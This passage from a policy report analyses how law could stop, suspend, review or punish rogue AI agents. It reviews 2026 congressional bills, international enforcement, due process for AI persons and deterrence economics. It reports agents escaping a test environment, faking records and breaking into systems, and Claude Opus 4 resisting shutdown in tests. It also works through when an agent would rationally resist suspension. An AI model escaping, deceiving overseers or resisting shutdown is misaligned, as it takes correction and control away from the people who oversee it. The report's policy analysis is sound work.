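These measures differ in how much they would obstruct an A-corp. Ohio's ban on AI officers would stop an AI from managing one. A simple ban on AI personhood might not, because the legal person is the company and the AI only works for it. None of the measures makes an agent harder to confine as property, and all of them rule out any legal objection by the agent. But Ohio's bill assumes that every AI has an owner or user. If a self-sovereign agent with neither has $50,000 in a wallet, the bill bars the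 agent from owning the money but leaves it unclear who does own it, or who should pay the agent's victims.

### Three bills in Congress

In the second half of 2026, members of Congress introduced three bills that relate more directly to confinement. Only the AI Kill Switch Act would let an official order a company to stop a running agent because of something the agent had done.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | Stop Rogue AI Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
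| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | An incident, such as a loss of control | None | What a system is able to do |
| Power | Order a company to restrict, suspend or shut down a model | Publish standards for finding agents and cutting off their access | Ban and destroy superintelligence, pause and license other advanced AI |
| Who holds it | Department of Homeland Security | National Institute of Standards and Technology | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
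| Penalties | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order | None announced | Dissolution for companies, up to 20 years in prison for people |
| Status | Introduced 23 July, in committee in late August | Introduced 9 September | Introduced 23 September |
| Does it confine agents? | Yes, through the company | No, but it helps organisations exclude them | Yes, if they count as superintelligent; otherwise it regulates developers |

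The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026), which Lieu introduced in the House of Representatives with the Republican Nathaniel Moran, covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. It applies to companies that sell access to such systems and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the whole system down. PolicyRisk's page tracking the bill listed it as in committee at the end of August.

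The emergency power depends on a "covered incident". One kind is conduct that the developer or operator didn't intend and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The other kinds, which require no damage, are sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring system, and loss of control. Loss of control includes a model pursuing a goal that nobody intended or obtaining its own weights without permission.

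If such an incident has occurred, the Secretary of Homeland Security can order the company to take proportionate action. The Secretary must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. The company must then preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has obeyed the order. The government checks this by audit or inspection. In this report's terms, the order is a suspension. The duty to preserve the weights stops the company from deleting evidence.

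Only the company can appeal. It has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary has five days to answer. If the Secretary doesn't answer in time, the request counts as refused. The order stays in force meanwhile. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The agent would get neither a notice nor a right to appeal. A hospital that relied on the model would get only a notice, although the Secretary must consider possible disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the shutdown rules.

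The bill might not have covered the attack its sponsors cite to support it. Its definition of an incident excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the July agents were taking a structured test. The Department could argue that the break-in at Hugging Face happened outside the test, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs. But the bill doesn't attach that condition to "other structured testing", as OpenAI could point out. The copy on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack, so the drafters may not have considered agents escaping from a test. Congress could fix this by ending the exemption once a system reaches anything outside the test environment.

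The bill also assumes that the company still controls the model. A developer that has published the model's weights can stop its own copies but not anyone else's. The penalties may also be too weak for the largest companies. A company that earns $500 million a year from its models makes about $1.4 million a day, so a fine of $20 million a day would soon ruin it. For one that earns $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, the same fine would take only about 15 per cent of its revenue. The government's power under the bill to ask a court to intervene is probably stronger, because a company that ignores a court order is in contempt.

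The Stop Rogue AI Act is much milder. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wrote the bill with the Republican Mike Lawler. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Gottheimer's office, explains that the National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop standards for controlling agents. An organisation following them would keep a continuous inventory of the agents on its network, verify who built and operates each one, monitor them live, and be able to revoke an agent's access at any time. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported a one-year deadline for the standards and a provision for tamper-proof logs.

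Federal agencies and contractors would have to build these safeguards into how they buy and use agents, while for everyone else the standards are guidance. Gottheimer overstated the bill's effect when he told the news agency IANS, in *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026), that the bill "puts a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country", because a private company outside federal contracting could ignore the standards without breaking the law. Inventories might still have helped the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered unnoticed. Some of the bill's supporters, such as the security company Palo Alto Networks, sell products that would help customers meet the standards.

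Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar set out their bill in a one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, on 3 September. The bill would ban anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence, and a new cabinet-level agency would "supervise the destruction" of any that existed. The agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, from other advanced systems. This is the only one of the three bills that would have the government oversee deletion.

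The trigger for destruction is a system's ability, regardless of its conduct. A superintelligent system that had never harmed anyone would be destroyed, while a less capable agent that had defrauded thousands of people would not. The July research model would probably have fallen between the two, as a candidate for supervised retraining. The justification is therefore preventive, as it might be when a state destroys a stock of smallpox virus.

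The September summary defines superintelligence to include any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the text introduced on 23 September as covering a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, which is narrower. Both versions also include a system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Ganglani, 2026) argues that no existing model qualifies. That is more convincing under the later wording, but even then it depends on which tasks a regulator counts. The disempowerment test is even harder to apply, because nobody can safely run an experiment to see whether a system can disempower humanity.

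Most of the bill regulates developers. It would immediately pause work on systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, roughly enough to train a model with 100 billion weights on 17 trillion words or word fragments. The pause would last until the new department was fully staffed and had written its rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that the bill would ban systems with "precursor" traits, including the ability to deceive humans or modify their own functions. Today's models already deceive people at times, so this clause could matter more than the ban on superintelligence.

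A company that broke the ban would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Stoll, in *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With ‘Corporate Death Penalty’*, explains that the phrase usually means forcing a company to dissolve or revoking its authority to operate. As with an A-corp, someone would have to keep the company's models from being sold with its other assets. The prison sentences would apply to people, and punishing developers is a separate question. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

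None of the three bills would do much about small agents. The Kill Switch Act's threshold of $100 million and the Sanders–Casar threshold of 10^25 operations would both exclude most models with 30 billion weights or fewer. Zhou and Freeman expect models of that size to be able to copy themselves across cheap household devices by the end of 2026. Thresholds make sense for a law aimed at catastrophes, but an agent could wipe a hospital's records even if its model cost little to train.

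### When weights, operator and victim are in different countries

A country can make a law that covers conduct abroad, but its police cannot raid a foreign data centre without the host country's permission. This makes every power described so far harder to use abroad.

If a Brazilian company runs an agent on rented servers in the Netherlands and the agent wipes a Canadian hospital's records, a Canadian court can order the company to stop the agent. But the company loses little by ignoring the order if it has no staff or assets in Canada. Canadian banks and networks can exclude the agent immediately, but Canada has to ask the Netherlands for help to reach the servers.

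All three countries belong to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a treaty under which Canada can ask the Dutch authorities to preserve the data quickly and later to search or seize it. Preserving the data protects evidence but doesn't stop the agent. Search and seizure often take months, while copying two terabytes of weights to another country at ten gigabits per second takes less than half an hour.

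The request might also fail for legal reasons, because many countries will search or seize property for a foreign state only if the alleged act is also a crime under their own law. If Dutch law requires that a human intended the break-in, and the evidence suggests that none did, a Dutch court could conclude that the break-in was not a crime. Giving agents legal duties, as O'Keefe and colleagues propose, would remove this obstacle only if both countries adopted them.

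The EU avoids some of these problems by controlling access to its market. The AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU, and to some whose systems produce output that people use there. When one country's authority restricts a system under Article 79 and neither another member state nor the Commission objects within three months, the other members must restrict it too. The EU can therefore exclude an agent from the markets of all 27 member states without access to its weights, but a developer with no European customers has little reason to comply.

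The Kill Switch Act could also apply to a foreign developer, because it defines a covered company by revenue and doesn't mention nationality. The Department could investigate abroad "consistent with applicable law", which in practice means with the other country's cooperation. It could collect fines only from assets within reach of a US court.

Sanders and Casar would make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls to prevent its development elsewhere. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without such an agreement. Lawler similarly told IANS that if the United States slows down while its rivals speed up, the result will be "someone else’s AI" and no gain in safety. This objection has some force against a pause on development, because a country that pauses falls behind rivals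 that don't. It is much weaker against a power to stop an agent that is attacking people, because a country gains nothing by letting such an agent run.

Police forces have sometimes acted together against software spread over many countries. In January 2021 authorities in eight countries, coordinated by the EU's police and justice agencies, took over several hundred servers that controlled Emotet, a network of hijacked computers that criminals rented out. They then used the network to send the infected machines an update that removed the malicious program in April, but Emotet had returned by November.

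## Fair procedure before and during confinement

Officials with the power to stop an agent must still decide how sure they need to be before stopping it, who may object, and when to let it run again. Lawyers call fair procedures for such decisions due process, and the US Constitution guarantees it to anyone the government deprives of life, liberty or property. Due process currently protects the people and companies that own agents, but not the agents themselves.

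In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026), Heather Alexander and Jonathan Simon set out the most developed proposal for extending due process to agents. Both work at the Laboratory for the Future of Citizenship, and Simon also works at the Université de Montréal. They ask what US law should do if a future AI system deserved the same legal standing as a human, and conclude that the authorities could still switch it off.

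### A right to exist that permits an off-switch

An agent with only corporate personhood raises no new problem, because the state can dissolve its company. Human beings are natural persons, whose basic rights don't depend on a government's permission. Alexander and Simon suggest six criteria by which an AI system might also qualify as a natural person: reasoning, autonomy, a lasting identity, sentience or consciousness, a firm inclination to act morally, and the ability to make and keep promises. Legislators would decide which are necessary.

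They don't think today's language models qualify, partly because no instance has the lasting identity needed to hold it to a promise. They also don't advocate building systems that would qualify. They call a ban on such systems a possible Plan A and offer their own work as Plan B in case somebody builds one anyway. A system that nobody could align probably wouldn't count as a person, so it would have no right to protection from permanent shutdown.

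Alexander and Simon hypothesize that an AI person would have a right to "continuity of existence", the counterpart of the human right to life. This right would protect the agent from permanent deletion and let it keep a persistent state and a single identity. Deleting the agent would violate the right, but suspending it would not, provided somebody preserves its weights and state, because everything that makes up the agent still exists. Suspension takes away only the agent's liberty, which governments routinely restrict. It may even harm an agent less than prison harms a human, since a prisoner lives through the sentence and grows older, while a suspended agent experiences nothing. Alexander and Simon compare suspension to dreamless sleep.

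The human right to life and security, which treaties such as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protect, weighs against the agent's rights. A government that fails to protect people from known killers can breach international law, and Alexander and Simon think this duty might extend to protecting people from dangerous AI. When rights conflict, courts commonly ask whether a restriction serves a legitimate aim and whether a milder one would work. If suspension is enough to remove the danger, a court applying this test should allow suspension and refuse deletion.

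### Quarantine, commitment and pre-trial detention

Quarantine is the closest precedent for stopping an agent as a precaution, because it requires no fault. In *Barmore v. Robertson* (1922), which Alexander and Simon cite, the Illinois Supreme Court upheld the home confinement of a woman who carried typhoid but was not ill. But officials are supposed to consider milder measures first. In *Enhorn v. Sweden* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Sweden because it had detained a man with HIV in hospital without showing that milder measures would not protect other people.

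Involuntary commitment to a psychiatric hospital depends on a prediction about behaviour, as the suspension of an agent would. In *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975), the US Supreme Court held that a state cannot confine someone for mental illness alone if he is harmless and able to live safely outside. Florida had held Kenneth Donaldson for almost 15 years. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the Court required states to justify commitment with "clear and convincing" evidence. That standard is higher than the one in most civil cases, where a claim need only be more likely true than not, but lower than the one for a criminal conviction.

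Alexander and Simon mention pre-trial detention but don't develop the idea. A US federal judge can detain a defendant as dangerous only after a hearing, and only if clear and convincing evidence shows that no conditions of release would keep other people safe. For an agent, such conditions might include a spending limit or loss of network access. A judge who applied the same rule to an agent would have to consider those measures before approving a longer suspension.

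These kinds of detention usually end when an infection passes, a patient recovers or a trial takes place. A suspended agent does not change, so after 1,000 days in storage it is as dangerous as on the first day. It can be released safely only if somebody examines it, retrains it or improves the safeguards around it. A right to regular review is therefore of little use unless somebody also has a duty to do that work.

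### One case from suspension to release

Suppose an agent recognised as a person buys medicines for a hospital, and one night it breaks into a supplier's network and wipes the records. Under Alexander and Simon's procedure, a monitoring system would immediately suspend the agent and save its weights and state. They want the monitor to be a trusted AI that is not a person. Their example is Scientist AI, a system proposed by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio that would be good at understanding the world but have few goals of its own. The monitor would be subject to limits like those on the police and would act on published indicators of risk. Agents would also commit to reporting themselves if they detected dangerous goals in their own workings.

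The agent has already done serious harm, so it goes to trial. If it had only shown signs of planning the break-in, a board of humans and AI persons would decide whether to restart it, under a lower burden of proof.

A suspended agent can't take part in its trial. Every AI person could therefore choose a representative in advance, either a human or a specialised AI, and the government would keep a register of these choices. A court could instead run the agent in a sealed virtual courtroom, if the judge was confident it couldn't escape. That would be hard to justify for an agent skilled at hacking, given that OpenAI's strongest models escaped from hardened virtual machines in the company's own tests.

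Officials restart the agent if the court acquits it. A conviction could lead to loss of liberty, permanent alteration or deletion. Alexander and Simon would hold deletion to the same standards as the death penalty. If the court orders a suspension and treats retraining as the counterpart of compulsory psychiatric treatment, the government would have to justify the suspension again at regular reviews. It might have to show that no recent alignment technique could correct the fault without harming the agent's autonomy. Officials would restart the agent once a technique had worked and the reviewers were satisfied.

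The representative would have to rely mainly on the agent's own records, which the agent might have faked, as some of the July agents did. Questioning a copy of the agent might help, but running one would create a second dangerous agent and arguably violate the first one's right to a single identity. The board's AI members also pose a risk, because many of the July agents adopted goals from other agents. At a minimum, members that run on the same model as the agent should not decide its case.

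Alexander and Simon concede that using probabilities to identify dangerous agents in advance may be the most controversial part of their system. The precedents they cite for predicting crime are controversial too. They include COMPAS, software that scores the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and laws that keep some sex offenders confined after their sentences end.

### Whether rights would obstruct a shutdown

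Alexander and Simon wrote in reply to four prominent opponents of AI rights, including Bengio. Meditations on Digital Minds' *On Bengio and Elmoznino's "Illusions of AI consciousness"* quotes at length from an article he wrote in *Science* with his student Eric Elmoznino. Bengio and Elmoznino argue that if AI systems had a right to survival, people might have little legal room to shut them down. They compare this to nuclear disarmament, which is hard enough even though nobody claims that the bombs have a right to be kept in working order. They also warn that an intelligent system that aims to preserve itself would try to control or get rid of humans, because they might turn it off.

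*Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's warning that AI companies with no humans behind them could lobby politicians and sue people. It also quotes Max Tegmark, chairman of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI. Tegmark said that granting robots rights would be the "dumbest thing we have ever done in human history".

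Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, worries mainly about what AI systems would come to believe. In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), he asks readers to imagine that the July agents had also thought they were being "unfairly imprisoned". He argues it may be impossible to control a system that believes it is conscious and has rights. Bengio and Suleyman both signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which demands off-switches for powerful AI and rejects legal personhood for any AI system.

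Alexander and Simon reply that the law would permit suspension, and that suspension would be enough in almost every case that matters for safety. They add that AI safety researchers have worried less about legal permission than about whether a very capable system would accept being switched off. Denying the system rights reduces paperwork but gives it more reason to resist. If the law guarantees that the system will be preserved during a suspension and that the suspension will be reviewed, the system has less to lose by accepting it.

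This argument works only if the guarantee makes an agent's expected loss from accepting suspension smaller than its expected loss from resisting. Suppose that an agent values its continued existence at 100 and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that nobody will ever restart it after a suspension. Its expected loss from accepting is 50. If it thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of resisting successfully and will otherwise be deleted, its expected loss from resisting is only 40, so it resists. If a legal guarantee reduces the chance of never being restarted to 5 per cent, the expected loss from accepting falls to 5 and the agent complies. But an agent that expects to succeed 98 per cent of the time has an expected loss of only 2 from resisting, so the same guarantee would not persuade it. The guarantee is therefore least likely to persuade the most capable agents, which are the ones the critics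 fear most.

Bengio's legal objection is weaker against suspension than against deletion. Under Alexander and Simon's procedure, officials suspend the agent first and hold the hearing later, so a lawsuit by the agent needn't delay the shutdown. Rights could still interfere with safety measures before a suspension. Brakel expects that AI systems with the right to sue would challenge even modest safeguards, and some might win. Alexander and Simon acknowledge that an AI person might have a right to privacy that conflicts with inspecting its internal workings, and they leave that conflict for later work. If such a privacy claim succeeded, their monitoring system would have much less information to use.

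Brakel points out that copies also make fair procedure difficult. If each of the 1,200 agents on the July message board had been entitled to a one-day hearing, a single panel sitting 250 days a year would have needed almost five years. Officials could hear the cases together, but that risks the kind of collective punishment Ball described. Alexander and Simon avoid most of these problems by requiring a lasting identity, which instances like those in July lack.

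Meditations on Digital Minds partly agrees with each side. The newsletter argues that dangerous AI systems whose interests matter would be entitled to a proportionate response, just as people are, so it would be wrong to destroy one if a milder measure would remove the threat. But that duty could leave a smaller margin for error, which is a reason not to create such systems. Alexander and Simon also accept that storing dangerous agents instead of deleting them may leave some risk.

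Idaho, North Dakota, Tennessee and Utah have already sided with the critics by banning AI personhood, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). The bans mainly stop judges from recognising an AI system as a person on their own initiative. Alexander and Simon's procedure would need new legislation in those states.

### Uncertainty about the agent's moral status

An agent has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake. Suleyman thinks today's systems have no interests. He argues that consciousness probably arises only in living things, which have to keep themselves alive. After readers objected to his essay, he clarified that he would change his mind if evidence of consciousness emerged (Landymore, 2026, *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights*). He still thinks it would be reckless to build conscious AI.

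A court could learn little about whether an agent is suffering by asking it. Suleyman notes that Anthropic trains Claude on a document that describes Claude's moral status as uncertain, so when Claude expresses the same uncertainty, it is repeating its training. The same problem would apply to a model trained to deny having feelings. A representative who told a court that an agent was suffering would need evidence other than the agent's own statements.

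Uncertainty about moral status is a much stronger reason to avoid deletion than to avoid suspension, because officials can restart a suspended agent if they later discover that its interests matter. Cold storage also avoids the suffering that a running agent might experience under tight restrictions, if it can suffer at all. Alexander and Simon suggest letting some quarantined agents experience a virtual reality of their choice, though they recognise that this may be unsafe with an agent likely to escape.

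### Whether a retrained agent is the same agent

Retraining is supposed to change whatever made the agent dangerous, which may be a large part of its identity. If the fault is narrow, such as a habit of using any password it finds, developers might correct it and leave the agent's memories, skills and other goals alone. If the agent did harm because of its general goals, correcting it means replacing them. Arbel and colleagues identify agents by their goals, so by their definition, successfully replacing those goals would end one agent and create another with the same memories.

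Alexander and Simon acknowledge that some philosophers would call this brainwashing. They think it may be possible to distinguish brainwashing from education, and that courts should require education where it is feasible. It is unclear how to draw that line for a neural network. Developers change the weights in both cases, and an agent that has learned to agree with its correction will endorse it whichever method they used.

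US law on forced medication suggests a stricter test. In *Washington v. Harper* (1990), the Supreme Court allowed prisons to give antipsychotic drugs to a mentally ill inmate against his will if he is dangerous and the treatment is in his own medical interest. Officials' main reason for retraining an agent would be to protect other people. The agent may benefit only because it would otherwise remain in storage, and a court would have to decide whether that benefit is enough.

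Keeping a copy of the original weights would make retraining reversible, but it would leave open whether the retrained version is the same agent. If it is a different agent, the convicted one remains in storage, unreleased. If it is the same agent, there are now two versions of it, and the stored one is as dangerous as before. An agent could avoid some of these problems by agreeing in advance, in the same document that names its representative, to certain kinds of retraining.

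### When storage becomes deletion

Alexander and Simon accept that a suspension that never ends is equivalent to deletion. Nobody can tell from a stored file whether anyone will restart it, so what matters is the chance that somebody will. If each annual review has a 10 per cent chance of leading to release, about 12 per cent of suspended agents will still be in storage after 20 years, compared with about 82 per cent if the chance is 1 per cent.

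The Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Jackson v. Indiana* (1972). Indiana had ordered a man confined until he was fit to stand trial, although his disabilities made it unlikely that he ever would be. The Court held that the state could keep him on that ground only for as long as it reasonably needed to determine whether he was likely to become fit soon. If he was not, the state had to release him or justify holding him on other grounds. Applied to agents, this rule would stop officials from renewing a suspension indefinitely while waiting for a fix that nobody was developing, though they could still argue that the agent remained too dangerous to release.

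Anthropic already stores retired models so that they can be restarted. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, from November 2025, it promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and every model in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews models before retiring them and records their preferences, without promising to act on them. It did this partly because of possible effects on the models' welfare, which it called its most speculative reason, but also to help researchers and users and to discourage models from resisting replacement. In tests using fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 had argued against being taken offline, and it sometimes misbehaved when it had no other way to prevent this.

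Alexander and Simon cite this policy as evidence that storage need not be prohibitively expensive. The promise covers only weights, not the memories of individual instances, so it would not preserve everything that their right to continued existence protects. It also lasts only as long as the company does. A public custodian would need a plan for that, for replacing worn-out drives, and for keeping software that can run the files.

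Running old models costs much more than storing them. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, and gave it a blog after it asked for somewhere to share its thoughts. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number, and it does not promise to do the same for other models.

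An agent suspended for five years might win its review and find that newer models do its old job better for less money. It would have lost its customers and perhaps its means of paying for computing, although Alexander and Simon say that a suspended agent gives up no future opportunities. They mention a possible right to the energy an AI person needs to exist, without endorsing it. If nobody has to pay to run the agent after its release, it may soon be back in storage, which could amount to deletion in practice.

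### Owners and customers who lose a working agent

Alexander and Simon's procedure protects the agent and says nothing about compensating its owner. Under current law, though, only the owner has a constitutional claim. The test for deciding how much process someone is due comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The US government had stopped George Eldridge's disability payments after reviewing his file, and he argued that he should have had a hearing first. The Supreme Court ruled that a hearing afterwards was enough, since he could recover the money if he won. It weighed three factors:

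- how much the person stands to lose;
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much extra safeguards would help;
- the government's interest, including the cost and delay that extra safeguards would cause.

Suppose an online shop relies on an agent to process its orders, and officials suspend the agent after an automated alarm. The shop stands to lose a day's profit, and the alarm may well be wrong. But a hearing before the suspension would give a dangerous agent time to do harm or copy itself. Because the government has a strong interest in acting quickly, the hearing can wait, though only for a few days if the shop can't survive long without the agent.

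If officials want to delete the same agent, all three factors favour a full hearing first. The owner would lose the agent for good, a careful examination could reveal a mistake that nobody could correct after deletion, and the government no longer has an urgent need to act because the agent is already in storage. Alexander and Simon point out that *Mathews* concerned an administrative decision and that criminal cases follow different rules, so *Mathews* would not settle what an AI defendant is owed at trial.

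Owners normally expect notice before they lose property, but an agent that handles its owner's email would read the notice too. Officials should therefore notify the owner immediately after the suspension, through a channel the agent had no access to. The notice should explain the evidence well enough for the owner to challenge it. Any appeal should go to someone other than the official who ordered the suspension, unlike a company's first request for reconsideration under the AI Kill Switch Act.

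Customers are in a weaker position because they usually have only a contract with the owner. They already lose access when developers retire models, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* tells them to move to a replacement as soon as possible. Some become attached to a particular model, and Brakel describes a campaign in early 2026 to save OpenAI's 4o. A sudden suspension gives customers no time to prepare, so a hospital or a bank should have a fallback before it relies on any one agent. Officials could also let another agent take over the work, with new passwords and a copy of the business records.

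The US Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes property for public use, but courts often excuse it from paying when it destroys property to prevent harm. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court held that Virginia could order owners to cut down cedar trees that spread disease to apple orchards, and that it did not have to pay them the value of the trees. By the same reasoning, the owner of an agent deleted by the government might get no compensation.

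Legislators could still compensate agent owners. The US Department of Agriculture compensates farmers for poultry destroyed to control bird flu, partly so that they will report outbreaks early. Since December 2024, it has required previously infected farms to pass an audit of their precautions to qualify again. A fund for agent owners could work similarly, paying those who took reasonable precautions or reported a problem themselves. It should also pay an owner whose agent turns out to have been harmless, since that owner has borne a loss for everyone else's safety.

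### How sure to be before stopping an agent

A simple formula shows how the standard of proof could depend on what is at stake. Let *p* be the probability that an agent is dangerous, *C* the harm from stopping a harmless agent, and *H* the harm from leaving a dangerous one running. Suppose correct decisions do no harm. Stopping the agent then has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *C*, because the decision is wrong only if the agent is harmless. Leaving it running has an expected harm of *p* × *H*. Stopping is better when (1 − *p*) × *C* is less than *p* × *H*, or equivalently, when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *H*).

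Suppose a one-day suspension of the shop's agent costs $2,000 if the agent is harmless, and a dangerous agent would do $98,000 of harm in that day. Officials should suspend it if the probability that it is dangerous exceeds 2 per cent. A 90-day suspension costs $300,000, including lost customers. If the shop would catch a dangerous agent before it did more than $500,000 of harm, the threshold for this longer suspension is 37.5 per cent.

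Officials deciding whether to delete an agent have to compare deletion with the alternatives actually available. If they assume that the agent will otherwise be free to do $10 million of harm, and that replacing it would cost $400,000, the formula's threshold for deletion is a probability of just under 4 per cent. If they could keep the agent in storage instead, *H* covers only the risk that somebody steals or restarts it. If the chance of that is 1 per cent, *H* is $100,000 and the threshold rises to 80 per cent.

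| Decision | *C* | *H* | Probability of danger needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suspend for one day or leave running | $2,000 | $98,000 | 2% |
| Suspend for 90 days or leave running | $300,000 | $500,000 | 37.5% |
| Delete or leave running | $400,000 | $10 million | 3.8% |
| Delete or keep in storage | $400,000 | $100,000 | 80% |

Moral status would raise the threshold for deletion further. If legislators valued the existence of a harmless AI person at $1.5 million on top of its value to the owner, *C* would be $1.9 million and officials would need to be 95 per cent sure. The threshold for a one-day suspension would hardly change if Alexander and Simon are right that suspension does the agent little harm.

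Evidence from an alarm that seems accurate may still fall well short of these higher thresholds. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 agents are dangerous, and that an alarm catches 95 per cent of them but also goes off for 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It will flag 19 dangerous agents and about 100 harmless ones, so a flagged agent has only a 16 per cent chance of being dangerous. That justifies a day's suspension but not 90 days. If investigators use the day to clear 90 of the harmless agents and mistakenly clear one dangerous one, each of the remaining 28 has a 64 per cent chance of being dangerous. Officials could then keep them suspended for 90 days, but would need more evidence to delete any.

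The formula also shows why officials might stop too many agents. Officials will get the blame for *H* if a dangerous agent does harm, but the owner bears *C*. Compensating owners out of the agency's own budget would correct this, although it might also make officials hesitate in an emergency.

The formula gives little guidance on catastrophic risks. If a dangerous agent could do $10 billion of harm in a day, a one-in-five-million chance of that harm is enough to justify a one-day suspension that costs $2,000. Nobody can estimate such a small probability for an individual agent, and officials who tried would stop nearly every agent. Restricting what every agent can reach is a more practical defence against harm on that scale.

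## Whether punishment changes how agents behave

Confinement can stop an agent whatever its goals are, but deterrence works only if agents that are still free refrain from offending because of what they or their goals would lose.

### The deterrence condition

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard condition in 1968. A threat deters a rational offender if the probability of being caught, multiplied by the penalty, is greater than the gain from the offence:

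*p* × *F* > *G*

Here *p* is the probability of being caught, *F* is the penalty and *G* is the gain.

Suppose an agent earns $500 a day selling market research and can use the money for its own goal. It could break into a competitor's database and take a price list worth $6,000 to it. If it were caught, a court would confine it for 30 days, and it would lose $15,000 in earnings. The threat deters the agent if its chance of being caught is above 40 per cent ($6,000 divided by $15,000). A 60-day sentence would lower that threshold to 20 per cent.

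A court can impose the penalty only if a victim notices and reports the break-in and investigators can prove it. If victims report half of all break-ins and investigators can prove 60 per cent of those, the agent's chance of being caught is only 30 per cent, and the 30-day sentence does not deter it.

The agent can also reduce its chance of being caught. Suppose that chance starts at 50 per cent, and the expected penalty of $7,500 deters the agent. If it can cut the chance to 20 per cent by spending $1,000 on hiding the evidence, the expected penalty falls to $3,000 and the break-in leaves it $2,000 better off. The July agents responded to the threat of a failing grade in much the same way.

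Longer sentences can only partly make up for poor detection. If an agent already expects to be deleted for a break-in, a court has no harsher penalty to deter it from also wiping the victim's records. A scale of penalties, like the graduated sanctions some platforms propose, reserves the harshest ones for worse offences.

It is also hard to say how much a month of confinement sets back an agent that can resume where it stopped. If its task is due tomorrow, even one day in storage may cause it to fail. If its goal has no deadline and its customers and savings will still be there afterwards, 30 days may make very little difference.

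### When many copies share a goal

Now suppose that 100 copies of the agent are working towards one goal, each earning $500 a day from different customers. One copy steals the price list and sends it to the others. If the list is worth $6,000 to each copy, together they gain $600,000, while confining the thief for 30 days still costs them only $15,000 in lost earnings. The theft is worthwhile even if the court catches the thief every time.

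The real loss may be much smaller than $15,000, because the group can replace the confined copy. If starting another one costs $200 and takes an hour, the group loses only a little over $200 from the entire sentence. The penalty is so small because copies are easy to replace, while having many of them increases the gain.

Confining all 100 copies for 30 days would cost the goal $1.5 million and bring the threshold back to 40 per cent, but the court would have to identify every copy that shares the goal and stop the group from starting new ones. A fine might be easier. If the copies keep their money in one wallet, taking $1.5 million from it would set the goal back just as much. The court would have to be able to reach the wallet, but it would not have to find any copies.

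### Whether only conscious agents can be deterred

The deterrence condition does not require the offender to feel fear. Arbel and colleagues argue that AI agents already change what they do when an option has drawbacks. If one approach fails, an agent tries another, and if an old computer would make a job too slow, it moves the job to the cloud. A legal penalty is one more drawback for it to take into account. They point out that even *E. coli* bacteria, which nobody thinks worry about the future, change direction as the nutrients and toxins around them change.

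On this view, a penalty can change an agent's behavior even if developers haven't trained the agent to respect the law. The agent only has to learn of the penalty while it is working, and the penalty has to interfere with its goal. An online simulation by Arbel and colleagues shows language models changing their choices as the legal consequences change. This is evidence that models can reason about penalties, but the choices were hypothetical, so the models had nothing at stake.

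AI Frontiers compares agents with companies, which aren't conscious but do respond to fines. It concedes that the comparison is imperfect, since a company responds through managers and shareholders who fear prison, lawsuits or losses of their own. An agent would have to respond because of its own goals. For example, a judge could bar an agent from buying computing power it needed to pursue them. The article accepts that nobody yet knows how much such penalties would affect an agent's behaviour. It suggests setting up a company run by AI agents and observing how they respond to the law, which might be possible because the state bans on AI personhood don't address whether agents may run a company.

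The argument that punishment changes how agents behave is most convincing for agents that last a long time and have their own resources, such as self-sovereign agents or the managers of an A-corp. Most agents today work for an hour on somebody else's account, so the account holder pays any fine. If a court suspends such an agent a month after it finished its task, the agent no longer has a goal that the suspension could obstruct.

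### The risk of making agents value their freedom

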